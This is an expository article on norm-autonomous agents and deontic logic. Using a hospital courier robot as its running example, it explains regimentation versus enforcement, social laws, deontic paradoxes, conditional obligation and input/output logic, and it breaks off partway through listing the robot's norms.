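# Norm-autonomous agents: deontic logic, norm acceptance and the assumption of full information

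## Agents, norms and what norm autonomy means

A norm-autonomous agent is a program or robot that represents norms explicitly and decides for itself whether to recognise, accept and obey them. Researchers on multi-agent systems developed the idea in the 1990s because they wanted independently built programs to share an environment without a central controller directing every step. They used deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, to express norms, and theories of belief, desire and intention to describe what happens inside an agent when it encounters one.

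### Agents and the courier robot

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a goal-oriented autonomous entity that pursues its tasks by communicating with other agents and by perceiving and acting on its environment. A multi-agent system is a changing set of such agents in a shared environment, along with the tools and resources they use, which have no goals.

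Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI agent computes its choices from three explicit stores. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, based on observation or on what other agents have told it. Its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the goals and plans it is working on.

Suppose a courier robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to the wards. An outside company built it, and it shares the corridors with robots from other makers. A standing hospital rule forbids courier robots to enter any ward under quarantine. One morning the infection-control office quarantines Ward 7 while the robot is carrying a box for a patient there who needs the medicine that afternoon. The robot believes that Ward 7 is at the end of the east corridor, desires to deliver every box on time, and intends to follow its current route.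 None of these is a norm. The quarantine rule is not a fact about the building, and the robot did not start out wanting to follow it, so the robot's designer has to decide where to represent the rule.

A norm here is a rule about what agents of some kind must or must not do, and which they can violate. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Regulated MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems) that a constraint no agent could break would look less like a norm than like a physical law such as the conservation of energy. A norm is also more than a habit. In a 1965 article, the sociologist Jack Gibbs found various mixtures of three ingredients in what people call norms: a shared judgement of how members of a group ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and reactions to what they do, including sanctions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) take up his article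 in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*. The ingredients don't always occur together. For example, nurses may agree that couriers ought to stay out of Ward 7 and still expect that one of them will turn up at the bedside.

### Regimentation and enforcement

The hospital can keep courier robots out of Ward 7 in two ways. The first is regimentation, which makes violation impossible by design. The hospital could fit a door that does not open for the robots, or have their makers delete the ward from every route planner. The second is enforcement, which leaves violation possible but uses sanctions to punish it or rewards to encourage obedience. The hospital could leave the door as it is, read the corridor logs, and, if a robot has gone in, take it out of service for a day. Noriega and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, call the second approach regulation.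 Under it, agents follow the rule because they choose to.

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, warn against designers' natural tendency to build norms into the system, an approach called regimentation, which looks safer. They worry most about open systems, which agents from different builders can enter and leave at will. Nobody running such a system can inspect or dictate how its agents make decisions. Some of the agents will be incompetent, and a few may be malicious.

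In an open system, designers cannot control much of what matters. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this with a bank account. The bank's software can make an overdraft impossible because the balance is stored in the software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. The same is true of commerce in general, since no marketplace can physically prevent a seller from keeping the money and failing to ship the goods. In the hospital, software can control the route planner but not what happens in the corridor. A courier whose maker never received the updated map will still drive to Ward 7, and a porter may have propped the door open.

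Software designers may try to make an act impossible but only make it difficult. Boella and colleagues retell an example from EverQuest, an online game run by Sony. Sony meant a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable and gave it an enormous amount of health. Close to 200 players from rival guilds joined forces and had nearly killed it when Sony intervened to save it. The players were furious, and Sony let them kill it the next day.

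Norms can also conflict, and if a system makes every violation impossible, an agent under two incompatible norms has no available action. Kampik and colleagues describe a vaccination centre that may give doses only to patients eligible under the current policy and must not let any dose go to waste. Thawed doses keep only for a short time. On most days the scheduling software can satisfy both norms, but if thawed doses are left over one evening and no eligible patient is within reach, it has to break one of them, which it can do only if its design allows violations.

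One reason to leave violation possible is that it sometimes benefits the system. Boella and colleagues argue that norms are general directives and that the people who write them cannot foresee every case. In some unforeseen circumstances, obedience helps nobody. The hospital wrote its quarantine rule to stop robots from carrying infection out of a ward. Suppose the courier robot could go in, hand over an urgent drug and stay inside until someone disinfects the robot. This would break the rule but still serve its purpose, and the patient would have the drug. A locked door would prevent it. Boella and colleagues also suggest that when violations increase, the norm usually needs changing or removing rather than stricter enforcement. A hospital that had regimented its rule would not have this evidence, because no robot could violate the rule.

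A designer still has good reason to make a rule impossible to violate when a single breach could do harm that no later sanction would repair, even if the system then occasionally blocks an action it should allow. Real systems mix rules that can be violated with rules that can't. Noriega and colleagues allow for some constraints that the system regiments, some norms whose violation always brings a sanction, and others where the enforcers use their judgement.

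### From built-in constraints to explicit norms

The first influential treatment of norms for artificial agents did not consider that agents might violate them. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) developed a model they had first presented in 1992. They imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could foresee every encounter between the robots, and robots that negotiated at every crossing would get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, such as keeping to the right. These are restrictions fixed in advance, which every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey.

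Such a law should restrict neither too much nor too little, and they worked out this balance for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their simplest traffic law sends all the robots round the grid in one snaking loop. No robots collide, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid, on the order of *n*² steps, to reach the next square. A subtler law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, sets up a coarse network of one-way streets on the grid and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n*. For a trip of length *n*, that is at most three times as long as a robot alone would take.

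Their general model shows what becomes of a forbidden act. A constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law prohibits it. A social law *sl* is a set of such pairs. A transition function *T* gives the set of states that may follow when an agent in state *s* performs *a* under that law, and it obeys the condition

*T*(*s*, *a*, *sl*) = ∅ whenever (*a*, φ) belongs to *sl* and φ is true in *s*.

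Let *a* be "enter Ward 7" and φ be "Ward 7 is under quarantine". During the quarantine, the set of states that can follow the robot's entry is empty. The model therefore contains no situation in which the robot is inside the ward after breaking the rule, so a designer cannot specify a sanction, an apology or a duty to be disinfected for that case.

In exchange, the model makes outcomes easier to predict. A stricter law leaves each agent fewer outcomes to plan for, but also fewer actions to choose from. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any state in a chosen set to any other, whatever the other agents do. Finding such a law is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (2024), Galimullin and Kuijer let a prohibition depend on any condition expressible in ATL, a logic of what groups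 of agents can bring about, and proved that finding a law remains NP-complete.

The guarantee of no collisions holds only if everyone obeys the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this, and listed "law-abiding citizenship" among the harder assumptions to relax. In their account, the programmers are the ones who obey, by reading the law and writing robots that cannot break it. The robots hold no representation of the law as a law, so they cannot tell a newcomer about it or notice that a neighbour is breaking it.

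Work on explicit norms represents rules in the agent, rather than leaving them only in the programmer's mind. In 1993 John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained that specifications of computer systems mostly just ruled out illegal behaviour, when it was important to specify what should happen if illegal but possible behaviour occurred. Boella and colleagues quote them in their 2006 introduction and accordingly treat norms as soft constraints. They define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and in which the normative system specifies how far the agents may change them.

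A 2008 article by Boella and colleagues divides the development into five levels. At the first, the designer imposes the norms off-line and the system enforces them automatically. At the second, agents represent norms explicitly and can discuss and negotiate them. At the third, agents can add and remove norms by following set rules. The article placed the systems that existed in 2008 on these three levels. At the last two, agents would create their own social and eventually moral reality. Each level takes more work to build than the one before, and moving up means that the design no longer guarantees compliance. *Autonomy vs. Conformity*, a Utrecht thesis on electronic institutions, points out that once norms are represented explicitly, compliance has to be secured by some form of enforcement.

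### Four criteria, and how norm autonomy differs from goal autonomy

An agent that represents norms explicitly is not necessarily autonomous about them. A robot could store the quarantine rule as a sentence and automatically obey every such sentence. In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum required more than this, and their requirements amount to four abilities.

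The agent can recognise a norm as a norm. When a message about Ward 7 arrives over the hospital network, the courier can come to believe that a prohibition exists, which is different from believing that the ward is closed or that a nurse would prefer the courier to stay away.

A norm-autonomous agent can judge whether a norm applies to it and decide whether to accept that norm. For example, a courier robot may conclude that a rule covers courier robots and comes from an office entitled to make it. If the same words had come from a visitor's phone, the robot could decline to accept them.

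The robot can obey or violate the norm even after accepting it and making staying out one of its goals, because it still has the goal of delivering the box.

A norm-autonomous agent can also issue the norm again to others and monitor whether they keep it. A courier that meets a newly arrived robot in the east corridor can tell it about the quarantine, and can report the robot if it goes in anyway. Agents therefore help maintain the normative system as well as being subject to it. This matters most for norms that emerge among the agents without being designed, because, as Boella and colleagues observe, their enforcement cannot be left to the system's infrastructure.

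All this may be hard to detect from behaviour alone. A courier robot with nothing to deliver to Ward 7 stays out of it all day, and so does one that has weighed the rule against entering and decided to obey it. Only the second has complied with a norm in the sense relevant to norm autonomy. The difference becomes visible when the robot gets a reason to enter.

Goal autonomy is a separate and more familiar property. *Autonomy*, a theoretical paper, describes autonomous agents as able to generate their own goals, choose among alternatives, and adopt the goals of others when this furthers their own ends. An agent can do all of this without having any say over norms. Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid robots receive their destinations from outside and plan their own routes. If they also chose their destinations, they would be goal-autonomous, but the traffic law would still bind them. Researchers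 who rank degrees of autonomy therefore often put freedom in carrying out a task at the bottom, followed by freedom to plan, freedom to set goals, and norm autonomy at the top. A goal-autonomous courier can decide that the delivery to Ward 7 is worth making. If it is also norm-autonomous, it can decide how much weight the prohibition deserves.

In the doctoral thesis *Norm Autonomous Agents* (2000), Harko Verhagen treated norm autonomy as part of a wider problem, which was how to make a multi-agent system efficient as a whole while respecting each agent's autonomy. Boella and colleagues reported in 2006 that Verhagen distinguished three solutions. Central control works but severely reduces the agents' autonomy. Control can also be built into the agents, as with social laws. Or the agents can coordinate through the structure of their society, which includes learning its norms. Verhagen also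 considered where norms come from. A legislator may design them, an institution may impose them on whoever joins, or they may emerge from the agents. Verhagen calls the agents norm-autonomous in the last case. This is a stricter requirement than the 1998 criteria, which an agent could meet even if it only judged rules made by others. The courier is norm-autonomous only in the weaker 1998 sense, because the hospital wrote its rule.

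The courier robot deals with that rule in four steps. In recognition, it comes to believe that the hospital prohibits couriers from entering quarantined wards and that the prohibition is in force. In acceptance, which the early models govern with formal rules, it adopts the prohibition as a goal of its own. Activation occurs when the infection-control office closes Ward 7, so that the general norm now applies to this robot and this ward. In compliance, the robot reaches the door, weighs the norm against the delivery using whatever strategy it has, decides whether to obey or violate the norm, and acts on that decision. The robot relies on information at every step, and critics of the early models objected that these models assumed the information was correct and complete.

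## Obligation, prohibition and violation in deontic logic

A robot that represents the quarantine rule explicitly needs a notation for the rule and a way to work out what follows from it. Deontic logic provides both. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, works well enough for a robot that keeps every rule, but it produces contradictions once the robot has broken a rule or received two that conflict.

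### The standard system

Modern deontic logic began in 1951 with a short article by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In the reprinted text, *Deontic Logic* (1956), von Wright leaves only permission undefined. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. With P for permission, F for prohibition, O for obligation and ¬ for "not", the definitions are

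F*p* = ¬P*p* and O*p* = ¬P¬*p*.

Most later logicians start from O and define F*p* as O¬*p* and P*p* as ¬O¬*p*, which is equivalent. Either way, a prohibition on entering Ward 7 is an obligation not to enter it.

Von Wright's letters stood for kinds of acts, such as theft or smoking. His successors let *p* stand for any sentence, so that O*p* means "it ought to be the case that *p*". This simplifies the logic but leaves out who has to do what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the usual fix, which is to add an operator meaning "this agent brings it about that". The operator lets us distinguish a rule that the robot must not open the ward door from a stricter rule that the robot must see to it that the door stays shut, whoever tries to open it.

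Standard deontic logic, also called KD, consists of ordinary propositional logic and three additions:

- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional ought to hold and its "if" part ought to hold, so ought its "then" part.
- Axiom D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem of the logic, so is O*p*.

The arrow is the material conditional of propositional logic. It is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so it is true whenever its "if" part is false. This property causes much of the trouble described below.

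Von Wright already accepted the substance of axiom D. He defended it by appeal to ordinary language, in which people refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He did not accept the rule of necessitation, because he saw no logical reason why an act that one cannot fail to perform should be obligatory. Later logicians adopted the rule mostly for convenience, since it makes deontic logic part of the well-studied family of normal modal logics, which also includes the logic of necessity.

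The logic defines O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. For each world, some worlds are acceptable, or ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world holds in them. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, P*p* if *p* holds in at least one, and F*p* if *p* holds in none. The logic also requires at least one acceptable world for each world, which makes axiom D valid. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* and ¬*p* would both have to hold in that acceptable world.

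A model for the courier robot needs only five worlds. Let *e* mean that the robot enters Ward 7 during the quarantine, *d* that it goes through the disinfection bay, and *h* that it hands the box to a nurse at the ward door. Suppose the hospital has only one bay, so a robot that uses it without need keeps others waiting.

| World | Enters (*e*) | Disinfects (*d*) | Hands over at the door (*h*) | Acceptable |
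|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| *w*2 | no | no | no | yes |
| *w*3 | no | yes | no | no |
| *w*4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| *w*5 | yes | no | no | no |

The robot does not enter in *w*1 or *w*2, so F*e* is true. It hands the box over in *w*1 and takes it back to the pharmacy in *w*2, so handing it over is permitted but not obligatory. Disinfection happens in neither, so F*d* is also true.

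Suppose now that *w*4 is the actual world. The robot has entered, and entering is still prohibited there. The logic allows this because it lacks the axiom O*p* → *p*, which would mean that every obligation is fulfilled. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws left no state in which a robot had broken the law. In deontic logic, *e* ∧ F*e* (∧ means "and") is a consistent description of a violation, and the ability to describe violations is the main reason to use the logic for agents that can disobey.

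A rule is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious how there can be a logic of rules. Philosophers call this Jørgensen's dilemma. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, describe the mainstream reply, which distinguishes norms from normative propositions, the statements that describe norms. The infection-control office creates a prohibition when it posts "couriers must not enter". A courier that repeats the sentence to another is describing the prohibition, and the description is false if the office lifted the quarantine an hour ago. Read as normative propositions, formulas such as F*e* suit a norm-autonomous agent well, because on hearing of a rule the agent stores a belief about what somebody has prohibited.

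The standard system's definitions make every *p* obligatory, forbidden or optional, even when the rules don't mention it. If the hospital's rules never mention cleaning drones, for example, a drone may go wherever no rule forbids it. According to Broersen and colleagues, logicians long accepted this view of permission naively. They now also work with explicit permissions, and with permissions that make an exception to an existing obligation, such as a signed waiver for one urgent delivery.

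### Ross's paradox

The first problem, Ross's paradox, arises from a three-line inference. Let *m* mean that the robot delivers the medicine, and *x* that it drops the box down the waste chute.

1. *m* → (*m* ∨ *x*) is a theorem of propositional logic, where ∨ means "or".
2. By necessitation, O(*m* → (*m* ∨ *x*)) is a theorem too.
3. By axiom K, O*m* → O(*m* ∨ *x*).

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, a principle called inheritance. If a robot ought to deliver the medicine, it therefore ought to deliver it or drop it down the chute, and it can satisfy this second obligation by dropping it. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published this puzzle in 1941 with the example that if someone ought to post a letter, they ought to post it or burn it.

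In Ross's paradox, an obligation to post a letter entails an obligation to post it or burn it. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda explained it by the habits of conversation, since nobody who knew that a letter had to be posted would say merely that someone ought to post or burn it. These replies have some merit, because the original obligation remains in force. A robot obliged to deliver a box still violates that obligation if it drops the box, even though it satisfies the derived obligation to deliver or drop it. The derived obligations therefore do no harm to an agent that checks its plans against all its obligations together. But an agent that scores plans by the number of obligations they satisfy could go badly wrong, because the logic lets it derive endless obligations that are easy to satisfy.

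Permission has a related problem. In *Deontic Logics*, von Wright observes that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally gives permission for each. The standard system doesn't support this inference. Adding it would make O*p* → P*q* a theorem, so any obligation would imply permission to do anything. For example, an obligation to deliver the box implies an obligation to deliver it or enter Ward 7, which implies permission to deliver it or enter Ward 7. With the added inference, this would imply permission to enter Ward 7.

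Inheritance causes a more serious problem when an obligation mentions a wrong that has already occurred. Suppose a technician ought to disinfect a robot that has been in Ward 7. If we write this as O(*t* ∧ *e*), with *t* for the technician's work, then O*e* follows, and the robot ought to have gone in. Arthur Prior found this pattern in 1958, using the example of a Good Samaritan who ought to help a man whom robbers have attacked. Habits of conversation can't explain the problem away, because O*e* contradicts the prohibition on entering the ward. Castañeda and others replied that the formula misstates the duty, which is to disinfect the robot if it has been in the ward. The entry is then part of the condition rather than part of what ought to happen. This reply is plausible, but whether it works depends on how the logic treats conditional obligations.

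### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when another has been violated. Apologies and fines are everyday examples. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard system cannot represent such obligations properly. His story concerned a man who ought to go to his neighbours' assistance, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't, and does not go. The courier robot can be in the same position:

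1. The robot ought to stay out of Ward 7: O¬*e*.
2. It ought to be that if the robot stays out, it does not disinfect: O(¬*e* → ¬*d*).
3. If the robot enters, it ought to disinfect: *e* → O*d*.
4. The robot enters: *e*.

Any hospital could find itself in this situation. The four sentences look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In the standard system they lead to a contradiction:

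- Axiom K turns O(¬*e* → ¬*d*) into O¬*e* → O¬*d*. The robot ought to stay out, so O¬*d* follows: it ought not to disinfect.
- The robot enters, and if it enters it ought to disinfect. So O*d* follows.
- By axiom D, O*d* implies ¬O¬*d*, which contradicts O¬*d*.

In propositional logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A robot using this logic to reason from contradictory premises could conclude that it ought to disinfect, that it ought not to, and any other claim, however unrelated.

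Sentences 2 and 3 are both conditionals, but the formulas treat them differently. Translating them alike restores consistency, but it turns a real instruction into a trivial consequence of another sentence. If we write sentence 2 as ¬*e* → O¬*d*, it follows from the fact that the robot enters, because its "if" part is then false. If we write sentence 3 as O(*e* → *d*), it follows from O¬*e* by inheritance, and so does O(*e* → ¬*d*). The hospital's ban on entering would then imply, with no further rule, both that a robot ought to disinfect if it enters and that it ought not to.

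Giving up axiom D doesn't work either, for reasons listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. O*d* and O¬*d* still both follow, although the story contains no dilemma, and in any normal modal logic that pair makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden. One can also derive O(¬*e* ∧ *d*), which means the robot ought to stay out and disinfect itself anyway, a result known as the pragmatic oddity.

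The table of five worlds shows the cause. The standard system only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It therefore can't capture the difference that contrary-to-duty obligations are about, which here is the difference between *w*4, in which the robot enters and cleans itself, and *w*5, in which it enters and goes on to infect other wards.

This is a serious defect for agents that can violate norms, because the logic fails in the cases for which the designers allowed violation. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, find the paradox in the Contract Net, a widely used protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it. Suppose the rules require all agents to bid, require an award once they have bid, and forbid an award if they have not. If a single agent declines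 to bid, the situation has the form of Chisholm's paradox. Braga and colleagues add that fault-tolerant systems need the same kind of reasoning, since they must take a corrective step after a failure. Broersen and colleagues call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard.

One old idea is to record violations explicitly. Alan Ross Anderson defined O*p* as □(¬*p* → *s*), where □ means "necessarily" and *s* means that someone has become liable to a sanction. This ties obligation to enforcement, but every theorem of the standard system remains a theorem, so Chisholm's four sentences are still inconsistent. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer moved the idea into a logic of actions. In this logic, [*a*]*V* means that doing *a* always leads to a state of violation *V*, so *a* is forbidden. An action is obligatory if not doing it leads to *V*.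 A designer can write that once the robot has entered, failing to disinfect leads to a violation. The order of the actions separates the duty to disinfect from the duty to stay out.

### Conflicting obligations and Chellas's minimal logic

The robot can have incompatible obligations even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose the pharmacy orders it to take the box to the patient's bedside, which requires entry, but infection control forbids entry. The two orders, written as O*e* and O¬*e*, directly contradict axiom D.

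A defender of axiom D can answer that these are only *prima facie* obligations, in the sense of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking has two *prima facie* obligations but, all things considered, one duty. On this view, the standard system describes the duties that remain after conflicting obligations are weighed. That may well be right about ethics, but it doesn't help the courier much, because the courier has to represent both orders before it can weigh them.

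Von Wright's 1951 system has a theorem that nobody can be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives. He noted that Thomas Aquinas had accepted this except when a person's own earlier wrong act had put them in that position. The system cannot express this exception because its formulas do not represent what the agent did before.

If we drop axiom D and change nothing else, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Normal modal logics allow aggregation, the step from O*p* and O*q* to O(*p* ∧ *q*), so O*e* and O¬*e* give us O(*e* ∧ ¬*e*). Since everything follows from *e* ∧ ¬*e*, everything is obligatory by inheritance. For example, a disagreement between two hospital offices would oblige the robot to perform unrelated and harmful actions, such as driving down the stairs. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

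Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic prevents the explosion by giving up aggregation. It keeps inheritance and replaces axiom D with the weaker ¬O⊥, under which no contradiction (⊥) is obligatory. In normal modal logics, ¬O⊥ and ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*) are equivalent, but *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) points out that in Chellas's system the second does not follow from the first.

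The semantics replaces the single set of acceptable worlds with several sets. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the definition. Each world *w* has a neighbourhood *N*(*w*), which is a collection of sets of worlds, and

O*p* is true at *w* if and only if the set of all worlds where *p* holds belongs to *N*(*w*).

The collection must not contain the empty set, and if it contains a set, it must also contain every superset of that set. One can think of each set as the worlds that satisfy one authority or standard.

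In the robot's case, infection control contributes the set {*w*1, *w*2, *w*3}, in which the robot stays out, and the pharmacy contributes {*w*4, *w*5}, in which it goes in. Let the neighbourhood consist of these two sets and all their supersets. Then O¬*e* and O*e* are both true. The two sets have no world in common, but the semantics does not require the neighbourhood to contain their intersection, so O(*e* ∧ ¬*e*) is false. The robot disinfects in *w*3 and *w*4, and {*w*3, *w*4} includes neither authority's set, so O*d* is also false and the conflict does not create an obligation to disinfect.

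Chellas's logic also loses some ordinary inferences. Suppose the robot ought to hand the box to a nurse, and ought to collect a signature if it does. We can write these obligations as O*h* and O(*h* → *s*), where *s* now stands for collecting the signature. The natural conclusion is that the robot ought to collect a signature. This doesn't follow in Chellas's logic, because deriving it requires combining the two obligations, and the logic drops axiom K along with aggregation. The inference fails even when nothing conflicts with either obligation. An agent using this logic would avoid explosion but would often fail to derive what its duties jointly require.

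The logic also lacks necessitation, which von Wright rejected too. It keeps inheritance, the principle behind Ross's paradox. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid the paradox by applying O and F only to simple contents, never to "and" or "or" combinations, so the obligation to post or burn the letter cannot be expressed. This seems a minor restriction for a courier with a short list of rules.

Chisholm's four sentences are consistent in Chellas's logic, since O¬*d* no longer follows. But *e* → O*d* is still a material conditional, and Engesser and Ciabattoni explain why this is a poor way to write a conditional norm. As long as the robot stays out of the ward, *e* → O*d* and *e* → O¬*d* are both true, so the robot can't use either to work out what it would have to do after entering.

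Other logicians have tried to preserve more inferences. Lou Goble restricted inheritance instead of aggregation. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) objects that Goble's logics come close to the power of the standard system only if the user adds premises by hand. Its adaptive logics apply the standard rules by default and withdraw a conclusion if it turns out to rest on a conflicted obligation. The robot would then conclude that it ought to collect the signature, while its two orders about entering would not lead to anything absurd. The robot must be prepared to withdraw conclusions, which an agent in a changing hospital has to do anyway.

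### Conditional obligation and factual detachment

Most logicians drew a different lesson from Chisholm, namely that "if the robot enters, it ought to disinfect" is neither an obligation attached to a conditional nor a conditional with an obligation inside it. They introduced a two-place, or dyadic, operator O(*q*|*p*), which means "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". By his own account, von Wright proposed the earliest such system in 1956. The version that became most influential goes back to Bengt Hansson in 1969, and it ranks worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into two groups:

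O(*q*|*p*) is true if and only if *q* holds in all the best worlds in which *p* holds.

An unconditional obligation O*q* is O(*q*|⊤), where ⊤ is something trivially true, so it depends on the best worlds of all.

Suppose the hospital ranks *w*1 and *w*2 equal best, then *w*3, then *w*4, and *w*5 last. In the best worlds overall, the robot stays out, so O¬*e* is true. In the best worlds where it stays out, it doesn't disinfect, so O(¬*d*|¬*e*) is true. The best world where it enters is *w*4, in which it disinfects, so O(*d*|*e*) is true. All three obligations hold together with the fact *e*, and none of these four statements follows from the other three.

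The operator also allows exceptions. O(*d*|*e*) does not imply that the robot ought to disinfect if it enters and the bay is leaking chlorine, because the best worlds where both conditions hold may differ from the best worlds where it enters. This inference is called strengthening of the antecedent, and *Dyadic obligations* (2024) treats its failure as one of the two main marks of a conditional obligation that allows exceptions.

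Its other distinguishing feature is the failure of factual detachment, the inference from a conditional norm O(*q*|*p*) and the fact *p* to the actual obligation O*q*. This is awkward for an agent such as the robot. When it is inside the ward, *e* and O(*d*|*e*) are both true, but O*d* is false because the best worlds overall are still *w*1 and *w*2. In fact, O¬*d* is true, so a robot that uses this logic to work out what it ought to do in the infected ward will conclude that it ought not to disinfect.

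We also cannot simply add factual detachment to the ranking semantics. The best worlds in which the robot enters are trivially worlds in which it enters, so O(*e*|*e*) is true. If the robot entered, factual detachment would then make entering obligatory, as it would anything else that anybody did.

Loewer and Belzer (1983) explain in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that logicians had to choose between two forms of detachment. David Lewis's systems, which use a ranking of this kind, support deontic detachment, the step from O*p* and O(*q*|*p*) to O*q*. A system by Azizah al-Hibri supports factual detachment and therefore lacks the principle O(*p*|*p*). No consistent extension of the standard system can have both, since together they again yield both O*d* and O¬*d*. Loewer and Belzer argue that the two systems formalise different notions. Lewis's describes what ought to be the case in an ideal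 course of events, and his conditional obligations give reasons that further facts may defeat. Al-Hibri's is meant to describe what someone actually ought to do now. The courier needs the second notion, but al-Hibri's system implies that a robot which is going to enter was never obliged not to disinfect, even while it was still in the corridor and free to turn round.

Loewer and Belzer's own remedy is to attach a time to each obligation. At any moment, only courses of events that share the actual past up to that moment can count as ideal alternatives. At one o'clock the robot is in the corridor, and in the best continuations it stays out and doesn't disinfect. At five past one it is inside, every continuation includes the entry, and in the best of them it disinfects. So O¬*d* is true at one o'clock and O*d* is true at five past, without contradiction. Peter Mott had made a similar point in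 *On Chisholm's paradox*, that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on a perfect world.

This allows a restricted factual detachment. From O(*q*|*p*) one may infer O*q* once *p* is settled, meaning that nobody can now prevent it. This works well for the courier, whose duty to clean up comes after the entry, but less well when the duty concerns how one does the wrong thing. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. Suppose likewise that the robot ought to enter through the airlock if it enters. Under unrestricted detachment, a robot that is going to enter would be obliged to enter through the airlock and therefore, by inheritance, to enter. Restricted detachment avoids this, but if the entry is settled only when the robot passes through a door, the obligation to use the airlock can be inferred only when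 it is too late to choose a door.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded in 2002 by distinguishing what is fixed given the agent's own decisions from what would be fixed whatever the agent decided. Once the robot has decided to go in, its entry is fixed in the first, weaker sense, though it could still turn back. It then has an actual obligation to use the airlock and disinfect, and an ideal obligation to stay out and not disinfect. To stop settled facts from becoming obligatory, their detachment rules also require that *q* and ¬*q* both still be possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this solution is consistent and avoids the pragmatic oddity, but asks which of the two obligations should guide action. If both should, the robot has incompatible instructions, and if only the actual one should, a robot can escape the duty to stay out by deciding to go in.

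Dyadic logics of Lewis's kind don't help with dilemmas either. O(*q*|*p*) excludes O(¬*q*|*p*), so if two offices give opposite orders for the same circumstances, the result is again a contradiction. Designers who want a robot to work out its present duties from a list of conditional rules have therefore often turned to formalisms such as input/output logic, whose basic operation is factual detachment.

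## Writing conditional norms so that an agent can apply them

Norms are neither true nor false, and the usual answer to Jørgensen's dilemma is to read formulas such as O*p* as statements about norms. The norms then do not appear in the logic. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, point out that "John ought to leave the room" is true or false depending on whether some authority ordered John to leave. The standard semantics represents better and worse worlds but not orders. A courier robot is given orders rather than a list of ideal worlds, so it needs a procedure that derives what it ought to do from the orders and the present facts.

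### Norms as rules

The robot has to keep facts and norms apart, because a norm stored as a sentence of ordinary logic contradicts the facts as soon as the robot violates it. Suppose the robot stores the quarantine rule as "the robot does not enter Ward 7". If it enters the ward, it also stores the fact that it has entered, which contradicts the stored rule.

Makinson and van der Torre (2000), in *Input/Output Logics*, write a conditional norm as an ordered pair (*a*, *x*), where *a* is the condition and *x* the content. If *e* stands for "the robot enters Ward 7" and *d* for "it disinfects", the pair (*e*, *d*) is the norm that the robot ought to disinfect if it enters. A pair is not a sentence, so it has no truth value and can't be negated or joined to another pair with "or". It works more like a line in a lookup table. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*,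 compare logic's role to that of a secretarial assistant, who prepares the facts before they go into the norms and unpacks what comes out.

Given a set *N* of norms, each written as a pair, and a set *A* of facts, the statement O*x* is true if and only if *x* is in the output of *N* for *A*.

Other approaches also avoid truth values. Braga and colleagues keep possible worlds but treat each norm as a world in which the agents uphold it, and they order the worlds to show which norm takes precedence. Input/output logic is closer to what a program does with a list of rules.

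### How the output is computed

The simplest operation, which Makinson and van der Torre call simple-minded output, is

out₁(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*))).

Cn(*X*) is everything that follows from *X* in propositional logic, and *N*(*X*) is the set of contents of all the norms whose conditions are in *X*. Working from the innermost operation outwards, the agent draws the logical consequences of the facts, collects the content of every norm whose condition is among those consequences, and draws the logical consequences of those contents.

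The courier has three norms, which restate Chisholm's puzzle as pairs:

- (⊤, ¬*e*): always, stay out.
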